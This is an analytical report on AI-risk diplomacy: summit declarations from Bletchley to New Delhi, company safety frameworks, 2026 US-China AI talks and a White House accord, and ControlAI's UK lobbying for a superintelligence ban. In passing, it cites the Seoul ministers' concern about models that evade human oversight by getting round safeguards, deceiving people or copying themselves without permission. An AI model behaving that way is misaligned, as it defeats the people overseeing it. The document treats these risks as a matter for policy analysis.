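How much officials learn from drafting a declaration depends on who drafts it and how long they spend on it. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the EU's member states approved the summit statement by a written vote. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the vote opened on 5 February and closed the next evening, after two extensions, with every delegation in favour. Officials may have studied earlier drafts, but the vote left little time for anyone new to the subject to learn about it. For the New Delhi summit a year later, the Council sent a draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), to its working party on telecommunications and the information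 society. Those officials already worked on digital policy, so the drafting probably taught little to people outside that field.

Consensus tends to weaken a declaration's wording because any participant can refuse to sign. Suppose five governments would accept warnings of strength 9, 8, 8, 6 and 3 on a ten-point scale, so the strongest text all five will endorse has a strength of 3. The drafters could raise it to 6 by leaving out the most reluctant government, but that may be the one whose behaviour matters most. Inviting a sixth government cannot raise the maximum and may lower it. Drafters often use flexible phrases to get around disagreements. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, states resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of advanced AI, which lets each state decide for itself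 what is appropriate.

### Future generations and nuclear war

Governments had signed texts about human survival long before they signed any about AI. In November 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. They warned that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened" and agreed that people alive today should strive to ensure "the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". This is more direct about survival than anything governments have since agreed at an AI summit. But they set no deadline, created no body to check on progress, and asked states and others to promote the declaration's ideals mainly through education and information. The 2017 proposal mentions the UNESCO text but describes most international decision-makers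 as still unaware of existential risk twenty years later, which fits its forecast that a UN resolution would have no noticeable direct effect.

On 3 January 2022, the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States affirmed in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on in Geneva in 1985. Russell and Einstein had asked governments for a similar public acknowledgement in 1955. The five leaders also said that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve to defend and to deter, so none of them made any concessions.

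Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later, and on 27 February President Putin ordered its nuclear forces onto heightened alert. The statement did not keep nuclear threats out of the war, but it gave other governments something to quote. When Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Bali that November, the White House reported that both men had repeated the sentence and opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Nobody can say how much this restrained Russia, which also had military reasons not to use nuclear weapons.

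The UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations on 22 September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In the Pact, states said they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". The declaration commits them, in general terms, to consider the needs and interests of future generations when they make decisions. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment, but the Assembly voted by 143 to 7 not to consider it and then adopted the Pact, including the declaration, without a vote. A body that can vote can adopt a stronger text than its most reluctant member would accept, although that member may then feel less bound by it.

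States agreed to review the declaration at a high-level meeting during the Assembly's 83rd session, which begins in September 2028, so it is too early to judge what it will achieve. The Pact's other annex, the Global Digital Compact, has already had results. States used it to call for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and the Assembly set up both in August 2025. UN staff could not have created either without the states' consent, so in this case a non-binding text did work as a mandate.

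### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined a year later. They agreed that the most capable general-purpose models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said the harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and they were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not mention extinction, although Sunak, their host, had quoted the scientists' sentence about it a week earlier.

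The signatories mostly promised to study the risks. They would build a shared scientific understanding of them, develop policies suited to their own circumstances, support an international research network, and meet again in 2024. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the text a landmark that recognised a consensus on AI's opportunities and risks.

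A smaller group, which did not include China, went further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU, and ten AI companies and laboratories as agreeing that it is important for governments and developers to work together on safety testing. The same ten countries and the EU later signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul. Britain therefore had a broad text that included China and a narrower one among allies, which is a common approach when consensus is hard to reach.

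The second summit took place in Seoul, and partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the leaders' text and the ministers' statement. The leaders' text was mild and mentioned only a "broad range of risks". The ministers' statement was much more specific. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised "severe risks" from models that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised severe risks from models able or inclined to "evade human oversight" by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without human permission.

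The Seoul text is more useful to an official than the Bletchley sentence, although "severe" is a weaker word than "catastrophic". Two governments could both endorse the Bletchley sentence while imagining different dangers. The Seoul text names behaviours that a laboratory can test for, such as a model deceiving its users or copying itself to another computer. The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

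The law firm Freshfields pointed out that China did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign individually either, though the EU signed as a body. Mexico and New Zealand signed but had not endorsed Bletchley. China's absence may have made the stronger passages easier to agree on, but it also meant that one of the two leading AI powers had not accepted them.

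The positions reversed at the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, where China signed the declaration and the United States and Britain refused. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. ThePrint also gives 58 countries. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61, perhaps because more signed later.

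The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits but did not repeat the warnings made there. The only danger they specifically promised to keep addressing was "the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning falsehood and manipulation. They announced a platform for AI in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI and jobs, but did not present the thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready.

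Britain and the United States had different objections. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice President Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Stronger language on security might have persuaded Britain to sign but would hardly have satisfied Vance.

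India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that people had expected the text on the Friday but it appeared late on the Saturday, and that the United States and China had both endorsed it. It had 88 endorsers at that point. The list later published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers, including the EU, a UN fund for agricultural development and 90 countries, among them Britain, Russia and Iran.

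The New Delhi declaration doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety", or mention the three earlier summits. Only one sentence seems to be adapted from the language agreed at Bletchley, where governments had affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

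According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration contained no concrete commitments. Governments welcomed or acknowledged voluntary projects, including a collection of tools for trustworthy AI, a network of institutions that use AI in science, and guides on training workers. They wrote six times that they "take note" of such projects. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that in UN usage this phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

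| Summit | Endorsers | Refused or absent | Strongest words on harm | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Research network, another summit |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | "severe risks", including models that "evade human oversight" | Work on thresholds and shared testing |
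| Paris, February 2025 | 58 to 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain | "risks of AI to information integrity" | Public-interest platform, energy and jobs observatories |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | No leading AI power | "potential security aspects" | Voluntary platforms and guides |

The growing number of signatories explains little of the weaker wording in the New Delhi text. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi text, including China and the United States. Only Nigeria and Türkiye did not.

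The hosts' aims probably explain part of the change. Britain called its summit to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems, while France and India wanted to attract investment and spread AI's benefits. The United States had also changed president three weeks before the Paris summit, and the new administration's dislike of regulation limited how strong a text it would sign. The New Delhi declaration was weakened before the leaders arrived. The security paragraph in the revised draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February was identical to the one governments endorsed eleven days later. Anyone hoping to strengthen a declaration would have to reach the host's drafting team weeks or months before the summit, because lobbying ministers there would be too late.

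### The institutes and the international report

The British government was already setting up its AI Safety Institute before the Bletchley summit, though accounts of the summit often include the institute among its results. The government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, more than a month before it announced the summit. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June. Sunak announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent institute, six days before governments endorsed the declaration.

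The American institute has a similar history. Kamala Harris, then vice president, announced it in London on 1 November 2023, the same day as the declaration, but it followed from an executive order that Biden had signed two days earlier. Both governments may have hurried to have something to announce at Bletchley. If so, the summit served as a deadline, and the declaration's negotiated wording played no part in the creation of the institutes.

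The network of AI safety institutes is better evidence that declarations help. At Seoul, the ten countries and the EU said they wanted "an international network among key partners" to advance the science of AI safety. Institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the EU held the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries could have cooperated without a declaration, as Britain and the United States had already agreed to do that April. But the Seoul texts gave officials in Kenya or South Korea support for the work from their own leaders or ministers.

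Britain and the United States soon dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes too. Britain's became the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both kept testing models. A technical programme can continue after a government stops using the language that launched it because, unlike a paragraph in a declaration, it has staff, equipment and a budget.

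The International AI Safety Report is the clearest product of the summits. At Bletchley, governments agreed to support a review of the science on advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. States resolved there to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel, but the writers are independent and do not recommend particular policies.

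Bengio and his colleagues could have written a review without any summit, but the summits led governments to nominate experts, which makes it harder for an official to dismiss the findings as the opinion of campaigners. The states at New Delhi did not refer to the report, even though its second edition had appeared days earlier. The report can keep supplying evidence to those who want it, but no government has to respond.

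### What companies did after Seoul

The Seoul summit also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises by AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* describes the first sixteen signatories, which included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as firms from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, such as China's Zhipu. An update of 7 February 2025 to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added more organisations, bringing the total to twenty.

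AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises the companies' promises as managing the risks of their models, holding themselves accountable for doing so, and being open about how they do it. Each company had to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explained how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

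METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, counted twelve companies with published frameworks of this kind in 2025. All twelve were among the twenty that had made the commitments, so eight had not delivered, at least in a form that METR counted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so those frameworks cannot be credited to it. The deadline seems to have mattered more to Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which all published in the first ten days of February 2025, as the Paris summit approached, though xAI published only a draft.

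Publishing a framework is also the easiest promise to check, because outsiders can see whether one exists. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it would really stop.

An earlier promise had already shown how vague wording makes compliance hard to judge. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British institute this access. Later that year, the British and American institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But the companies had not publicly agreed on which models the institute could test, how early, or how deeply, so a developer could give some access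 and say it had kept its word.

The Seoul text has also allowed critics to accuse a company of breaking a promise, rather than only of acting irresponsibly. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitment to openness by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without full information on safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

### The agreements of September 2026

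The American president put his name to two agreements about AI risk in one week of September 2026. The first was between Washington and Beijing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' accounts of it. On 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next day, China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". In both accounts, the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the next exchange would take place by November, according to the American timetable. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed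 to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", and he later ordered federal agencies to use the term. Researchers and campaigners use "superintelligence" only for the far more capable AI that the 2025 statement sought to ban. An American commitment on "SI incidents" therefore covers an ordinary AI system that breaks into a computer network, and does not mean the government accepts the campaigners' argument.

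A channel of this kind could be useful even if neither country changes its policy. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites a scenario from the researcher Christopher LaRoche, in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it did not attack on purpose. But the two governments had not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought a treaty like those on arms control was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

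Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and that of Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a similar version. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government put the military understanding in a written statement.

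The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Shenzhen meeting brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, so the two countries were starting to talk about AI risk without competing any less. Without a text from the meeting, later negotiators have no agreed language to cite. Biden and Xi had produced such language on a narrower point in November 2024, when the White House published their agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

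Trump's second agreement was with companies. On 29 September he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As only one government signed, it is not an intergovernmental declaration, but it too is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

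- internal controls that monitor what models can do, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent them from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs

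The signatories added that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the accord currently creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so a company can choose an evaluator and a method that suit it. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai called this part of the deal a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules for auditors, but anyone relying on an audit would need an answer to her question.

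The administration has followed up on the accord. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force met the signatories on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would introduce the controls, all by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These deadlines make the accord much easier to check.

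### Whether declarations are empty or first steps

Sceptics argue that states sign declarations only when doing so requires no sacrifice. Much of the history fits this view. Russia endorsed a statement against nuclear war and made nuclear threats within two months. Ministers at Seoul hoped to have risk thresholds ready for Paris, but the Paris signatories presented none. Governments endorsed a text warning of catastrophic harm in 2023 and one without the word "risk" in 2026, and they faced no consequences for the change.

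But governments would not argue over the wording if it did not matter at all. Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future, and Britain and the United States accepted diplomatic embarrassment in Paris rather than sign. They may have been playing to audiences at home, but they must have thought that somebody would take their signature seriously. The sceptics also overlook the UN's scientific panel on AI and the government support behind Bengio's report, both of which came from non-binding texts.

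Defenders see declarations as first steps, arguing that states which agree on something easy get used to cooperating and accept firmer commitments later. The sequence from Bletchley to Seoul seemed to fit this pattern. Within seven months, governments had gone from a general warning to a list of dangerous capabilities, and sixteen companies had promised to set limits. The Paris and New Delhi summits then moved away from firmer commitments, but in November 2026 a separate call from Paris for independent evaluations showed that this trend is not fixed.

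The theory in the 2017 paper is modelled on climate policy. It allows for stalls and for progress that takes decades, so three years of AI summits are too few to refute it. But this also lets a defender describe any retreat as a pause. The theory would be easier to test if its supporters predicted specific progress, for instance that a future summit will agree on the thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul.

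The promises that produced results each made a particular party responsible for delivering something that outsiders could recognise, usually by a date. Bengio's team had to write a report, and each company had to publish a framework before Paris. The plan for shared thresholds had a date too, but it made no single government responsible, and ministers described it only as an "ambition". This pattern helps officials decide which clauses to fight for, though it does not prove that precise drafting causes compliance, because governments and companies may be precise only about what they already intend to do. A negotiator with one request to make at the next summit would probably gain more by asking for a named office with a budget and a reporting date than by asking to restore the word "catastrophic".

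## Briefing legislators and asking them to sign a statement

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, briefs legislators in private and then asks them to sign a public statement. The briefings teach legislators about the issue before they sign, which organisers of open letters rarely do. The signatures give the campaign a result it can count, whereas people who run courses rarely find out whether participants did anything afterwards. ControlAI's largest effort so far has been in the United Kingdom, where it approaches members of both Houses of Parliament and of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

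### From cold contact to signature

The campaign has five stages: cold contact, a briefing, a request to sign, a public statement by the legislator, and action in Parliament. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes the early stages from her work as a ControlAI policy adviser. She first looked for legislators who were already interested in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to others too, and kept writing until they answered. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her for the reminders. At the end of a meeting, she asked which colleagues might also be interested.

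García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the people she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from asking a chatbot for help with a simple task such as writing a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. A 45-minute briefing was therefore useful to them whether or not they agreed with it. Several said they often heard from technology companies about AI's benefits and found it refreshing to hear about the risks.

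García Martínez begins by handing the legislator the one-sentence statement of 2023, explaining who its best-known signatories are, and waiting while the legislator reads the names. She does this because a legislator has no reason to take her word that AI might cause human extinction. If the legislator suspects that chief executives are hyping their products, she points to the academics on the list and to employees who were willing to give up valuable shares to speak out. She then explains the technology in phrases the legislator can repeat, such as that AI is "grown, not built". She also brings press articles and opinion polls to show that voters care.

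One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask what they could do, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that she has since raised practical steps earlier in the conversation. Signing the campaign's statement is one step any backbencher can take, whatever their party or committee.

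The statement has three short paragraphs. It first repeats the 2023 warning about extinction and attributes it to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

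Staffers and MPs who saw the text early on told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez found this discouraging and sometimes believed them. The campaign kept the word because leading experts describe the danger that way and she did not want to change their message. She also thought a handful of early reactions was enough evidence to change a minor point but not a central one. Legislators have since signed the statement, so the prediction was wrong. It is still unclear how many more would have signed a milder text, and the Simon Institute found that talk of existential risk put off some UN officials.

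The statement is also easier to sign than the word "extinction" suggests. Signatories accept that experts have warned of extinction, which is a matter of record, but don't have to predict it themselves. They assert only a danger to national and global security. The government had already promised the regulation, so Labour MPs could sign without opposing party policy. The statement does not ask for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI argued for one more directly once legislators knew the subject better.

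### What the conversion rate measures

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three of those she met had signed. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the total, peers 35% and devolved legislators 22%. On 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories from more than 160 meetings, according to a comparison of campaigns that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ninety-three of them sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

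The campaign's 125 signatures from 160 meetings would be a rate of 78%, but ControlAI reports a conversion rate of about 48.5%. That rate counts only politicians who did not support the campaign before they met its staff, and excludes those who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting had started. Even if all 160 meetings had been with unconvinced legislators, a rate of 48.5% would have produced only about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 of the 125 must have come some other way. lgonza and the co-author attribute five to ten signatures to emails from constituents, who had sent more than 10,000.

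Leaving these people out makes sense when measuring what a briefing achieves, but the rate also excludes every legislator who ignored or declined the invitation. Legislators who accept a 45-minute meeting with a group that warns about superintelligence are probably more curious or more worried than those who don't. Later meetings often came through existing supporters, who would naturally suggest colleagues likely to agree. If the rate applied to all of the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses, nearly 700 would sign after a briefing, but the campaign's record contains no evidence that they would.

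The share of people who signed also rose over time. If ControlAI counted it the same way throughout, about 23 of the first 70 people signed, or a third, and about 55 of the next 90, or three in five. The advisers may have become better at explaining the danger, or more people may have already learned about it from the news. García Martínez thinks the first supporters took a greater risk, and that others found it easier to join once trusted colleagues had. Common knowledge should have this effect, but friendlier introductions would also raise the rate.

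ControlAI could separate these explanations by randomly choosing when to brief the legislators who accept a meeting. It could brief half of them immediately and the rest three months later, then compare how many in each group had signed by the time the second group's briefings began. The difference would measure the effect of a briefing on legislators willing to attend one.

The campaign gained signatures more slowly in 2026, although García Martínez wrote early that year that the message was spreading "faster and faster" through Parliament. It passed 100 supporters in December 2025, about a year after it began in earnest, and took another five months to reach 125, so the rate fell from about eight a month to five. On 30 July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the total at "more than 125". ControlAI had begun to work on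 legislation by then, so its staff may have had less time to collect names.

### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author set ControlAI's campaign beside eight others in Britain, chosen for variety and relative success. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some of its staff. ControlAI supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism. They conclude that the campaign recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate in the group, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

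| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus with broad principles | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |
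| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 parliamentarians | About 3 years |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months |
| Greenpeace | Pledged to vote with the climate in mind | 223,737 voters | About 12 months |
| Results UK | Joined cross-party parliamentary groups | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years |
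| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |

These commitments differ too much to rank the campaigns by their totals. An MP who signs a parliamentary motion may have nothing more to do, while one who backs a particular bill has to defend its contents. lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as a high commitment, equal to Zero Hour's. That seems generous, because ControlAI's signatories endorsed a promise their government had already made, while Zero Hour's endorsed a specific bill. But ControlAI's subject was much newer. At the start, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

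Zero Hour is the closest match to ControlAI's campaign. ControlAI gained 125 signatories in 16 months, or about 94 a year, and Zero Hour gained 246 in 5.5 years, or about 45 a year. But ControlAI's total includes 32 devolved legislators, while all of Zero Hour's supporters were MPs or peers. Both campaigns gained about 35 MPs a year, with about 46 in total for ControlAI and 192 for Zero Hour. ControlAI's two-to-one lead comes entirely from peers and devolved legislators, who may be worth recruiting but cannot vote in the Commons.

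Several other factors affect the comparison. ControlAI's start date is uncertain, because lgonza and the co-author count from December 2024, while García Martínez writes that briefings began in September 2024. The earlier date lowers the yearly rate from 94 to 75. Zero Hour's average covers more than five years, and a campaign may slow down after approaching its most likely supporters. ControlAI also had about three people working on Parliament, while Zero Hour had one or two. But Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency, and it could ask 75,000 registered supporters to press their MPs.

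lgonza and the co-author also calculate that ControlAI recruited 8.9% of all parliamentarians and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign 6.8% of all councillors. The 8.9% needs correcting, because it appears to divide all 125 signatories by the membership of the Commons and Lords alone. Only 93 of the signatories sit in those two houses, about 6.6% of the members, so the two campaigns reached almost the same share. Still, three staff with no contacts in Parliament got about one in fifteen of its members to sign a text on a subject that most had hardly considered. That is a considerable achievement, even if others have recruited MPs as quickly.

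### What the signatories did in Parliament

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI under control. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in the UK, and to seek an international agreement prohibiting it.

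Two other peers used lines that García Martínez had recommended the previous May as easy to remember. Baroness Foster said that AI systems are grown rather than built, and Lord Goldsmith quoted the chief executive of Anthropic as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. Both lines were public, so the peers could have found them elsewhere. But Baroness Ritchie mentioned "helpful briefings" from ControlAI's advisers in the same debate, and Foster thanked the organisation three weeks later. The peers were probably repeating what they had been taught, nearly word for word. Baroness Kidron instead warned about dependence on American companies, and Baroness Bennett about power cuts.

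Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point where people use it. He added that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. He did not take up any of Fairfax's three requests.

The second debate, on 29 January, concerned an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hansard (2026) shows that Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened it for Labour, also thanked ControlAI. Ten members spoke before the minister, and about half of them opposed a moratorium or doubted that it could work. Lord Tarassenko, who had consulted colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thought it unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones would have welcomed one but saw no prospect of it while Trump was president. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided halt would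 let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first. Hunt had anticipated such doubts, pointing out that states had reached agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons in difficult times.

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, did not commit the government to a moratorium and declined to speculate about legislation. Both were short debates without a vote, so the government could answer without conceding anything. It had shown some openness in a written answer of 12 November 2025, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where Lloyd wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used the same sentence three weeks later in another answer on the UK Parliament record. Officials had evidently agreed on a standard reply, so the department had at least had to decide on the government's position.

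The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment known as NC12 with ControlAI's help and tabled it in the Commons on 18 March 2026, with eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs as co-sponsors. It would have changed the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency where large-scale disruption of infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life was reasonably likely. The minister would also have had to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that NC12 could have been the first law anywhere to define superintelligence.

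The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The article argues that the measure could work only with international agreement on when to use it.

Sobel went further on 8 September and introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had written it with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, as ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. The bill would:

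- prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI in the UK, with fines or prison for offenders
- let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute to such a system
- oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban

Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities concerned. This avoids measuring intelligence, but a regulator could be sure that a system met the definition only after testing it or seeing it overcome human authorities. Much of the bill's practical effect would therefore depend on how the government defined and controlled precursors to superintelligence.

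Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. A ban is a much stronger request than the regulation that ControlAI's original statement called for. That statement had 93 supporters at Westminster in May, so some of them did not sign the letter, though they may only have lacked time.

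Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government refused to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. Mondaq expected the bill to go little further without government backing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that private members' bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and seldom win the government's support. Sobel has framed the case around making the government treat superintelligence as a national security threat, and a bill can help with that even if it fails.

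A Commons committee proposed a different law that November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs from three parties warned that the most capable models were advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes the proposed regulator, which could pause dangerous training, block the release of a model and suspend services. The proposal is close to the binding regulation that ControlAI's signatories had requested, and committees, unlike signatories of a statement, have a right to a government reply.

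### Backbench support and ministerial access

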